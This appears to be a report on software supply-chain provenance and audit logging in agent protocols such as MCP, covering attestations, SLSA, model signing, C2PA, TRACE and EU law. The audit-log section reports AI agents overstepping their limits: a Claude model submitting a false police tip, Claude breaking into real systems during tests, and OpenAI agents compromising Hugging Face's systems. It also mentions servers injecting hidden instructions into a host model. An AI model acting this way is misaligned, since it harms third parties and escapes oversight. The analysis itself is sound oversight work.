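On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. They used TanStack's own release pipeline, so the packages carried valid provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of this on npm, the main JavaScript registry. A similar attack in 2024 used the Ultralytics image-recognition library's own workflow to publish two malicious versions on PyPI.

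Such cases are still a small part of the problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that attackers had sent 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions, just under 3%, through a project's own trusted publisher. After an attack, investigators can also use provenance to see which workflow produced the bad file. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* gives the Ultralytics incident as an example.

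As with Sharif's signed tools, a valid signature doesn't prove that the code is safe. It also doesn't cover the code's dependencies, and it can point to the wrong source. Some workflows edit the code after the build starts, and the attestation then records the commit that triggered the build instead of the one that went into the package. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), most registries' signatures identify who built a package but not which registry supplied it. This matters when an attacker puts a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private one.

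### What SLSA postponed

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a producer protects software on its way from source code to finished package. Google published the first draft in 2021, and OpenSSF now hosts the project. SLSA's *Requirements* listed the criteria for each of the draft's four levels. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, had three levels.

| Requirement | First draft | Version 1.0 | Late 2026 |
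|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance from a build service | Level 2 | Build Level 2 | Unchanged |
| Isolated builds, with provenance their users can't forge | Level 3 | Build Level 3 | Unchanged |
| Reliable history of source changes | Level 3 | Postponed | Back, from Source Level 2 |
| Review of every change by two people | Level 4 | Postponed | Back, at Source Level 4 |
| Hermetic builds, which declare every input and have no network access | Level 4 | Postponed | Not on the list of current work |
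| Complete record of build dependencies | Level 4 | Postponed | A differently designed Dependency track is in draft |

SLSA's notes on version 1.0 describe it as "less ambitious" than the draft. The maintainers preferred to release a small, stable specification soon and postponed requirements that were likely to change again. The old levels were also cumbersome, because a producer with an excellent build system got no credit for it until its source controls were equally good. Splitting the levels into separate tracks fixed this. OpenSSF's *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments* (2023) said the split should make adoption easier, and announced plans for a Source track and a Build Level 4.

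SLSA (2025) added the Source track in version 1.2, released in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* requires an organization at the top level to have two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch. The track is more detailed than the old requirements, so SLSA was phasing in its source-code requirements when it postponed them, although the delay lasted two and a half years.

SLSA's maintainers have in practice dropped the requirement for hermetic builds for now, though they haven't said they abandoned it. More than three years after OpenSSF announced the plan to include it in Build Level 4, SLSA lists only the Build Environment and Dependency tracks as work in progress.

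That omission has measurable consequences. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source and compare the results with the published files, then traced the causes of mismatches in a smaller sample. The most common cause, accounting for 47 of the 185 they identified, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. The first draft's Level 4 would have required producers to declare and record those versions.

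Not all of the change was dilution. The first draft was an alpha version with a warning that its upper levels might change, so nobody lost a protection they had been promised. Version 1.0 also explained how to verify provenance, where the draft had covered only how to produce it. This matters because provenance stops few attacks unless someone verifies it.

The new numbering can mislead buyers. A vendor can advertise Build Level 3 as "SLSA Level 3", even though it does not require the authenticated history of source changes that the draft's Level 3 required.

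### Many attestations, few checks

Estimates of how many packages have attestations range from 2% to over 50%, depending on what the researchers counted.

| Source | What it counted | Share with attestations |
|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Latest versions of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| PyPI | Uploads to PyPI during 2025 | 17% |
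| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases, 2024 to 2026 | 25.9% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2024 to 2026 | 51.4% |

The lowest figures include packages that nobody has updated since attestations became available. The highest figures cover the packages people are most likely to install, so they are a better measure of everyday exposure.

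Defaults explain much of the growth in attestations on PyPI. Projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically (Sigstore, 2024), while projects that build their packages another way have to do extra work to produce them. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing (PyPI, 2025).

Verification has no comparable default. The widely used Python installers pip and uv don't check attestations before installing a package, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Trail of Bits is building a way to add these checks to pip but hasn't released it.

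AI coding assistants don't reliably check provenance either. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install six research programs. Some had valid signatures or attestations, and some had ones from the wrong signer. In 1,920 trials, the assistants opened this evidence only 9 times before installing, and they never ran a command to verify it. Making them ask for approval before each command didn't help. In a smaller supplement with more capable models, the most expensive model also verified nothing.

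Six programs are a narrow sample, and the assistants installed them from local source copies, where a signature may seem less relevant than in a registry download. But the result supports Shan's conclusion that the program running the model (the host, in MCP) has to do the checking.

#### What happens when an installer refuses

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, shows what enforcement might look like. In November 2025 its developers added an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Packages that never had provenance still install, which avoids most of the disruption of a universal requirement.

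Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Semver 6.3.1 caused 14 of those failures. A maintainer had published this security fix by hand for users of an older version, and the rule blocked it because it looked like a compromised release. Of the 4,516 public GitHub repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 make an exception for semver 6.3.1.

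The rule also flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, all of which attackers had published with stolen credentials. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding their own provenance, because the rule checks only that provenance exists, not that it names the right repository. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, since registries usually remove malware within hours. Later versions of pnpm include a one-day delay by default, though they still accept a newer release if no older one fits.

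Provenance also helps independent rebuilding less than expected. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without using the attestations, which raised the share of successful matches by at most 3.6 percentage points. Packages with attestations did much better than other packages even when the researchers ignored the attestations, probably because careful projects are more likely to adopt them.

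### Why registries could require two-factor login

Package registries made a different safety feature compulsory. In 2022, npm began requiring two-factor login, which needs proof of identity besides a password, from maintainers of its most important packages. RubyGems did the same for its most popular packages that year. PyPI has required it of every user since January 2024.

Some developers objected. When PyPI announced in 2022 that maintainers of its most-downloaded projects would have to comply, the developer of the atomicwrites package deleted it and uploaded it again to reset its download count, which briefly broke other people's software. PyPI kept the policy, and few maintainers had a practical alternative, because Python's installers look for packages on PyPI by default.

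A two-factor rule is much easier to enforce than a provenance rule. The registry can check the second factor at login, and a maintainer who refuses loses only the ability to publish, while existing packages keep working. If pip started refusing unattested packages now, installs would fail for millions of users because of decisions that maintainers made years ago.

PyPI could instead require attestations only for new uploads, but this would still burden volunteers who build packages on their own computers. They would have to move to one of the limited set of build services from which PyPI accepts attestations. PyPI has been expanding this set, for example by supporting companies' own GitLab servers for trusted publishing.

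Two-factor login doesn't protect a project whose upload token an attacker has stolen. In 6 of the 12 incidents that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the attacker had only a token. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. An OpenSSF working group recommends it, and five large registries had introduced it by September 2025. GitHub, which runs npm, had planned to let adoption grow gradually, but *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) acknowledged that attackers "are not waiting". RedMonk reports that after the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, GitHub also decided to abolish its oldest type of token and require stronger two-factor methods.

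PyPI's two-factor rule is a clear case of a neutral foundation making a safety feature mandatory and enforcing it. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, could do this because it runs PyPI, a service that developers need. OpenSSF can recommend the same practices, but it can't enforce them by blocking uploads.

### Signed models

A downloaded AI model is a collection of large files, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who replaces one file can change the model's behavior, and nobody can spot the change by reading the numbers.

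Under OpenSSF's model signing specification, the signer hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The person downloading the model recomputes the hashes and compares them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. The software works with Sigstore, ordinary certificates or a plain pair of keys, so a company can use the signing method it already has. The specification followed in June.

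NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes work with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. That would give model authors the kind of default that helped on PyPI. But these are only two catalogs, one of them with a prototype, and OpenSSF can't make other sites or the programs that load models check signatures.

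Even if every developer signed its models, those signatures would not cover many of the files people use. To run a model on a laptop, people usually quantize it first, storing each weight with fewer bits. A third party often does this, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. The third party can sign the new file, but that signature proves only who made it, not that it came from the original model without tampering.

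The obvious way to check a quantized model is to quantize the original again and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and found that none had all the information needed to do this. They all lacked a record of the build environment, such as the compiler settings, partly because the file format has no field for one.

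Liu and Tsai then tried four repositories that disclosed more than most. After supplying two details missing from the published descriptions, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with a negligible loss of quality. The setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, the program most of these repositories rely on. Making it the default might help verification more than another signature format would.

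Signatures also don't show what data a model was trained on. Only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in their metadata, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). People who use a model through a company's website don't receive the weights, so they have no files to check.

### Who publishes an MCP server or runs an agent

When the official MCP registry opened, a developer had to log in to a GitHub account to list a server under that username. To list one under its domain, as in `com.example/file-store`, a company had to place a code in the domain's settings or on its website.

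The registry holds descriptions of servers, while their code stays on npm, PyPI or elsewhere. The registry checks that a package contains the server's registry name, to stop people from listing someone else's package as their own. An npm package, for example, needs the name in a dedicated field.

These checks make it hard to impersonate `com.example`, but anyone can buy a similar-looking domain and pass them. The checks also don't show which source code went into a package. For a remote server, the registry has no package to inspect, and the operator can replace the program at any time without changing the listing.

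The Agent Name Service (ANS) extends the same idea to agents. It became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with support from 11 organizations. ANS ties each agent's name to an internet domain and publishes the agent's identity through DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. Outsiders can audit registrations through a public log. The specification also covers how to monitor for unauthorized changes and how two agents verify each other. The Linux Foundation reports that the directory service of AGNTCY, another of its agent projects, can already verify ANS identities.

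ANS could help a company confirm that a booking agent belongs to the hotel chain it claims to represent, but not that the agent is competent or honest. Its specification is separate from MCP and A2A, so ANS joining the same foundation doesn't oblige either protocol's maintainers to require it.

### C2PA and the records that platforms remove

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a standard for recording where images, video and audio came from. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organizations founded the coalition in 2021 within the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

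A C2PA-enabled camera attaches a signed record, often called Content Credentials, to each photo. The record contains a hash of the image and details such as the device and the time. If someone crops the photo in a compatible editor, the editor adds a second signed record that refers to the first. An AI image generator can attach a record labeling the picture as synthetic. Viewing software checks the signatures against a list of trusted certificate authorities.

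In 2025 the coalition started a conformance programme that decides which products can get certificates under its official trust list. The programme assesses whether a product follows the specification and how well it protects its signing keys. Google's Pixel 10 phones reached the higher of the two security levels that year, and their camera app attaches records to photos by default.

Certified products can still be faulty. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could be made to sign an image it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. As with Wi-Fi, a certification programme is more useful if someone can withdraw approval after a failure.

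The bigger weakness is that sharing a file often removes its record. Social networks usually compress uploaded images and discard their metadata, including the C2PA record. This saves space and protects people who don't realize their photos contain their location. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real footage, and it put the notice in the description.

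The standard lets a publisher add an invisible watermark to an image, or store a fingerprint of it, so that software can find a copy of the provenance record online after a platform has stripped the original. This is only a partial remedy, because both methods are optional and the platform or viewer still has to look for the copy.

A browser could refuse unencrypted pages once most sites had encryption, but no platform could sensibly refuse every photo without a provenance record. Billions of genuine photos have none, and some photographers have good reasons to remain anonymous. A missing record therefore can't count as evidence that a photo is fake. Requiring platforms to preserve and display existing records would be more realistic, and some lawmakers now favor this.

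### How binding each scheme is

Producing a record and checking it can have very different degrees of force.

| Scheme | Producing the record or proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login on PyPI | Mandatory to use | PyPI always checks |
| Package attestations on PyPI | On by default with trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow, otherwise optional | PyPI checks at upload, but installers don't have to |
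| SLSA | Optional, with mandatory rules inside each level | Optional |
| OpenSSF model signing | Optional | Optional |
| Publisher's name in the MCP registry | Mandatory to use for listed servers | The registry checks before listing |
| Agent Name Service | Optional | Optional |
| C2PA | Optional, but on by default in some products | Optional |

The protocol's maintainers could enforce requirements through the MCP registry, much as PyPI can through its login page. They could require attestations for new listings whose code is on npm or PyPI, where many developers can already produce them with little effort. Remote servers would need another kind of evidence, because users never see their code. The rule would also have little effect while hosts let people connect to unlisted servers without a warning.

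## Audit logs in agent protocols

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a police site that collects tips. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip, which had never reached an investigator, in the site's records with a spam label.

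Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The delay is more worrying, and a lack of records doesn't explain it. The police had the tip on file, and Anthropic could still identify the model and the date months later. But the police had no easy way to trace the tip, because web forms have no standard field showing that an AI agent filled them in or who is responsible for the agent, and Anthropic had far more records than its staff could read.

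Anthropic had already run into this problem with its cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems and found three. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the first pass flagged. The company found no other case as serious.

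Outsiders couldn't check this themselves. In a letter to Anthropic that September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for.

Claude submitted the police tip through a web form, so a logging rule in MCP might not have covered it. But people investigating a harmful MCP tool call would need the same information.

### What a record of one tool call needs

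Suppose the assistant clearing out old drafts deletes three files that someone still needed. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would want a record like this:

| Information | In the file-store example | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee who made the request | The host, and the server if it requires a login |
| Agent | The application, its version and the model | The host, while the server has only the details that the client supplies |
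| Authority | A token with the scope `files:write`, and the user's approval | The server sees the token, and the host sees the approval |
| Action | The delete tool and the three file names | Both |
| Result | Three deleted files, or an error | The server, and the host if the server reports it accurately |
| Time | When the call arrived and when it finished | Both, though their clocks may disagree |
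| Protection against alteration | A signature or fingerprint that exposes later changes | Whoever keeps the log, preferably with a copy elsewhere |

Programmers' debugging messages rarely contain all of this. A message such as "delete finished in 84 ms" helps someone fix a slow server, but it doesn't identify the user or the files. The programmer chooses which events to log, and an administrator can turn the messages off or delete them when the disk fills up. An audit log has to record every call it is meant to cover, because any missing entry may be the one needed later.

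The authority field, which records what permitted an action, is easy to overlook. In a post about a tool for recording what coding agents do, Khare points out that a record of an agent's activity doesn't prove that an action was allowed. If the log shows a deletion but not the token or the user's approval, an investigator can't tell whether the assistant exceeded its permissions or the user approved the deletion by mistake.

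### Why MCP deprecated logging, sampling and roots

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated three core features. The maintainers' reasons are in SEP-2577.

| Feature | What it does | Main grounds for deprecation | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The server sends the client messages about its own operation | Other logging tools are mature and widely used, and this one gives every client and server more to build | The standard error stream for local servers, or OpenTelemetry |
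| Sampling | The server asks the host's model to generate text | Few clients support it, and it is complex to implement | The server calls an AI company's model directly |
| Roots | The client tells the server which folders to work in | Few clients or servers use it, and servers may ignore it | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings |

Contributors chose roots, sampling and logging at a meeting because these features had the "weakest adoption-to-complexity ratio", according to Model Context Protocol. Nobody appears to have calculated this ratio. For roots and sampling, SEP-2577 cites a chart of which clients support each feature. For logging, it gives no separate evidence of low adoption and relies on the feature's overlap with other tools.

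The three features still work, and under the lifecycle policy they could be removed in the September 2027 release at the earliest. The maintainers considered turning them into extensions but decided that this would complicate existing libraries, which would have to treat each feature as absent unless the other side offered it.

#### The human approval step in sampling

SEP-2577 lists human approval first among the things that make sampling hard to implement correctly, ahead of choosing a model and handling security. The MCP specification had recommended that a person be able to review and reject a server's request before it reached the model. Host developers had to build that step, and few supported sampling.

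The deprecation of sampling is probably the best evidence in MCP's record that maintainers can count a safeguard as a drawback when they evaluate a feature. But they deprecated sampling and its approval step together. Keeping sampling without the approval step would have been a much clearer sacrifice of safety. They also argued that the deprecation would improve security, because a malicious server could use sampling to feed the host's model hidden instructions or extract private data.

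Under the suggested replacement for sampling, a server calls an AI company directly and can send it the user's data without asking the user or telling the host. The host then has no record of the request, whereas with sampling it could have logged both the prompt and the user's decision. So the deprecation makes the host safer from its servers but could make the servers' use of AI harder to audit.

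Roots was a weaker safety feature than it appeared. A client could use Roots to tell the file-store server to stay in the drafts folder, but the server could still work elsewhere. An authorization scope that the server enforces gives much better protection.

#### Whether logging was a safety feature

A suspicious reader could conclude from SEP-2577 that the maintainers dropped a safety function to make MCP easier to adopt. They cited the burden on developers, and they deprecated the only channel in the core protocol that was called logging. MCP does not require developers to use either replacement, OpenTelemetry or a local server's error stream, and the error stream has no common format.

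The details better support the more innocent explanation. MCP's logging channel was for debugging, and OpenTelemetry is better at that. The server chose which messages to send, and the client could ask it to leave out less serious ones. MCP's rules also prohibited personally identifying information in these messages, so a compliant server that deleted a user's files couldn't have named the user. A dishonest server could have sent false messages or none.

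SEP-2577 also left unchanged the recommendation, in the chapter on tools, that clients log tool use for audit. But the maintainers have never made this a requirement or specified what the log should contain. When they announced the July release, they told developers that actions in MCP Apps go through "the same audit and consent path" as a direct tool call (Model Context Protocol), but that path consists of whatever the host's developer has built.

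### Trace identifiers and OpenTelemetry

The July release did standardize one feature that auditors could use, a trace that links the steps of a request as it passes through several programs. The sender's message includes a `traceparent` value containing one identifier for the whole trace and another for the current step. The next program keeps the first identifier, creates a new one for its own step and notes which step came before. An investigator could use these identifiers to connect the user's request in the host to the deletion on the file-store server.

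Some libraries, including the official one for C#, already worked this way. The maintainers wrote SEP-414 to stop other libraries from choosing incompatible names, such as `traceparent` with MCP's usual prefix, which would have broken the link between records. The rule applies only to products that pass on trace information (Model Context Protocol), and it doesn't require any product to pass it on or to record anything.

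Official libraries handle these identifiers differently. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to the Python library in March. Every installation now includes the code, but it records nothing until the developer connects it to a tracing system. The basic record then contains the type of request, the name of the tool, a request number and whether there was an error, but not the user, the arguments or the result. The Ruby library passes the identifiers through unchanged and leaves any recording to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

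#### Whether OpenTelemetry records content by default

OpenTelemetry, a CNCF project, provides common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for AI include agreed names for details such as the model and the number of tokens used. They also cover whether to record what the user wrote and what the model produced.

An early version of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI allowed developers to capture prompts and answers as long as there was a way to turn this off, partly for privacy (*Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*). A 2025 version recommended against capturing them by default (*Semantic conventions for generative AI events*). In 2026, OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, still described capturing this content as opt-in because it so often includes personal data. It added that the conventions for agents and tools were less settled than those for ordinary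 chat.

This default is sensible for monitoring but poorly suited to auditing. A trace of the file deletion would probably show that the assistant called the delete tool, when it did, and how long the call took. It would normally omit the file names, because they came from the model. Many companies also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough for finding slow servers, but it could leave out the call that did the damage.

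Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes subproject, has proposed sending identifiers for the user and the agent along with the trace. The identifiers would go in `baggage`, another field whose name SEP-414 standardized. This would fill two of the gaps, but baggage isn't signed, so any program along the way could change them.

### Kubernetes audit logs are off until someone configures them

Audit logging has been a stable feature of Kubernetes since 2018. Every request to inspect or change a cluster goes through the core server program, so the log can cover them all. Each entry records the user, time, action, object and outcome, and can include the role that authorized the request.

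The administrator controls the log with a policy file, an ordered list of rules. The first rule that matches a request sets one of four levels:

| Level | What Kubernetes records |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | Who did what, to which object and when, without the content |
| Request | The metadata and the content of the request |
| RequestResponse | The metadata and the content of both the request and the response |

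A company might record permission changes in full, ignore routine health checks, and use the Metadata level for stored passwords to keep them out of the log.

Kubernetes records no audit events unless someone supplies a policy file. Some cloud companies change this default. Google's hosted service always logs administrative changes, while Amazon's doesn't deliver audit logs until the customer turns them on. As with RBAC, the vendor or the administrator decides whether to use audit logging, and the conformance tests don't cover it.

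The history of Kubernetes suggests that good audit logs don't spread on their own, but it also shows that a detailed log can be practical in a very widely used system. MCP's maintainers could borrow Kubernetes's four logging levels, though MCP has no single server that all calls pass through. A company's gateway is the closest equivalent, but it misses any server that employees connect to directly.

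### Interceptors and the missing deliverable

SEP-1763 is the proposal closest to standard audit logging in MCP. It would add interceptors, which are components that check, change or record messages between clients and servers. A company could write one interceptor and use it with every server instead of building separate logging for each. The proposal dates from November 2025 and has its own working group, but it was still a draft in July 2026, according to *MCP interceptors* (2026) by WorkOS, which sells login services for MCP servers.

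The draft defines three types:

- Validation interceptors check a message and can block it.
- Mutation interceptors change a message, for example by removing a phone number.
- Observability interceptors record a message and can never block it.

An audit log would normally belong to the third type. If it failed, the assistant would still delete the files, and nobody would have a record. The designers wanted to prevent a slow or broken logging service from stopping all work, which is reasonable for debugging. But a company may prefer to block consequential actions that can't be logged. Kubernetes gives administrators this choice through a setting that rejects a request if the server can't record its arrival.

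Some developers are already building stricter versions. In one project, the agent signs its request and the server signs its response, so each side has evidence of what the other sent. A host can't see a server's log, but it could refuse servers that don't return signed responses, much as Chrome refuses unlogged certificates. Another developer argued in the discussion that a system that produces logs but allows actions it can't check may be worse than one with no controls, because it looks compliant.

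MCP's maintainers named audit trails in their March 2026 roadmap, but their November roadmap includes no deliverable for audit trails, logging or interceptors. They say unlisted work may still make the next release, but proposals outside the priorities face a longer queue and a "higher bar for justification" (Model Context Protocol). The planned work on agent identity should help indirectly, since a log is much more useful if it reliably identifies which agent made a call.

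### Making records hard to falsify

A company investigating its own agent might be tempted to edit the log. Two Internet-Drafts address this, though neither binds MCP developers.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard record with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome. Sharif, who also wrote the MCPS proposal for signed messages, cites the logging duty in the EU's AI Act as a reason for the format. The records form a hash chain. In simplified form, the fingerprint of record *n* is

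*h*ₙ = SHA-256(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, changing an old record makes every later fingerprint wrong.

A hash chain doesn't stop the log's owner from changing a record and recalculating the later fingerprints. Detecting that change requires either a copy of a recent fingerprint held by someone else or a signature that the owner can't recreate, and signatures are optional in Sharif's draft. A chain also can't reveal an event that the agent never recorded.

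*Verifiable ACRs* (2026), the other draft, covers whole conversations between agents and people. It is meant to let auditors detect unauthorized tool calls and cases where an agent's actions don't match its written reasoning. It would use existing IETF methods to produce evidence about a running system and store that evidence in a form others can check.

#### How TRACE works

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to give outsiders a reason to trust a record even if they don't trust the company that produced it. OPAQUE, which sells secure computing products, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. They introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance of TRACE. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

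A TRACE record depends on special processors that can isolate a program. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs in a protected part of the processor, with its memory encrypted so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read it.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software running there and signs it with a key tied to the hardware.
3. The software combines this evidence with the name of the model, a fingerprint of the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data and a fingerprint of the agent's tool calls.
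4. A verifier checks whether the hardware evidence is acceptable and adds its verdict.
5. A public registry stores an entry for the record, and the registry's design makes it difficult to remove or change the entry later.

Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, compares the evidence TRACE produces to a tamper-resistant receipt. OPAQUE argued for the standard on the grounds that written policies don't prove which controls were active while an agent ran. It cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a security test. The argument is fair, although OPAQUE, AMD and Intel all sell products that TRACE makes more useful.

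The record itself contains little information about what the agent did. In the sample published with *TRACE v0.1*, the section on tool calls contains only a fingerprint of the list of calls and the number of calls, which is three. An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the full list, but only if someone kept it. Without the list, the auditor can't find out what the three calls were.

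The sample also includes a fingerprint of the weights of a Claude model. Anthropic runs its models on computers that its customers don't control, so a customer's processor couldn't verify this fingerprint without separate evidence from whoever ran the model. Even a perfect record would show only that the agent ran under a certain policy, not that the policy was wise or the agent's decisions correct.

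TRACE is optional, and its developers warned that the first version might change in ways that break existing products. Its library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads are a poor measure of how many companies use it, as they are for MCP. Requiring TRACE for all of MCP would be impractical because most people's laptops lack the necessary hardware. It makes more sense for a bank or hospital whose auditors won't accept the company's word.

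### Privacy and storage costs

The most serious objection to compulsory audit logs is that they create another copy of people's private data. An assistant may read medical letters, salary lists or messages from people who never agreed to use it. If every host and server had to keep this content, attackers could steal it from many more places, including servers run by hobbyists with no security staff. Employers could also use the logs to monitor everything their staff ask an assistant.

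Storage is a weaker objection for basic records. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day. At one kilobyte each, records of the user, tool, time and outcome would take up about 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping 100 kilobytes of content for each call would take another 36.5 terabytes a year. These sizes are invented, but content usually accounts for most of the storage cost, and making it searchable adds more.

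A logging rule could therefore require basic records for every call and content only for calls that delete, publish or pay for something, similar to the audit levels in Kubernetes. Logs kept under this rule would have shown who ordered the file deletion and which files were involved, without copying their contents.

OpenTelemetry contributor lmolkova (2025) expected that large or sensitive content would eventually need separate storage, with only a reference to it in the trace. A company could then restrict who reads the content and delete it without destroying the rest of the log. If the log keeps a fingerprint of the deleted content, the company should mix a secret random value into the content before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could recover a phone number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched.

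Deleting logs quickly reduces the privacy risk, but it can remove them before they are needed. With a thirty-day limit, Anthropic would have lost its record of the police tip before it told the police, and its record of the January security incident long before staff noticed the incident in August. Keeping basic records longer than content would be a reasonable compromise, though investigators would sometimes need details that had already been deleted.

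MCP's maintainers could avoid burdening small servers by requiring hosts to keep the logs, much as they put the new authorization rules on clients. A conformance test could run a known series of tool calls and then check the log the host exports. But the maintainers would first have to agree on an export format, and nobody has that task on the current roadmap.

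## Law and government pressure on foundations

From December 2027, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan in the European Union will have to keep logs of how the system worked. The law applies to the companies that make and use AI systems, so it puts no duty on MCP's maintainers. But the bank's software supplier will have a stronger reason to want good audit logs in MCP.

The supplier can pay engineers to join a working group and write an audit format into the standard, much as Bloomberg planned to extend MCP for regulated financial firms. Or it can build logging into its own gateway, which is quicker and needs nobody else's consent. If every supplier builds its own logging, the logs will differ in content and format, and an investigator will struggle to match the bank's records with those of an outside server.

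A legal duty could change the decisions of the 1,000 server makers in the invented example, where the safety feature was worth only 1 to a company that added it. Suppose regulated customers now refuse to buy from companies without the feature, which raises its value to 6. At full cost, 500 companies add the optional feature instead of 83. A mandate also no longer drives companies away. Joining is worth 9 to the first companies, which is enough to attract 750 of them. Their arrival raises the value above 12, the highest cost, so the rest join too. With shared libraries, all 1,000 add the feature without a mandate. This assumes that every server maker has regulated customers, which is far from true of hobbyists.

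### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. It gives manufacturers duties related to all three safety features. If a product's risks warrant it, the manufacturer must protect the product against unauthorized access and record relevant activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out. The manufacturer must also list the product's main software components, although this is weaker than a signed statement of who built them.

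A company that sells a desktop AI assistant is a manufacturer under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, so the assistant may have to record its activity by default, whereas MCP only recommends that clients log tool use. A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act generally doesn't cover a server offered purely as an online service, unless the server belongs to the manufacturer of a product that needs it to work.

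#### What an open-source steward must do

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts foundations in a separate category, the open-source software steward. The Art of Service's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) explains that companies can also be stewards if they support a project without directly selling it. OpenSSF publishes a flowchart to help organizations work out whether they are stewards, manufacturers or both.

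The Linux Foundation seems to fit this description for MCP's software libraries. The specification is a text, so it probably isn't a "product with digital elements".

A steward has three main duties:

- It must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* adds that it must document this policy "in a verifiable manner".
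- It must cooperate with the authorities that supervise products and give them its documentation if they make a reasoned request.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the product. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act sets no earlier date for its article on stewards, so on a plain reading that article also applies from December 2027. In July 2026 the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance, which isn't binding but which supervisors are expected to consult.

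Stewards don't pay administrative fines for breaking these rules, as heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes. An authority can still order a steward to correct its conduct.

None of this requires a foundation to put any feature into a specification. A steward could meet all its duties while authorization in MCP remains optional and an audit log is only recommended.

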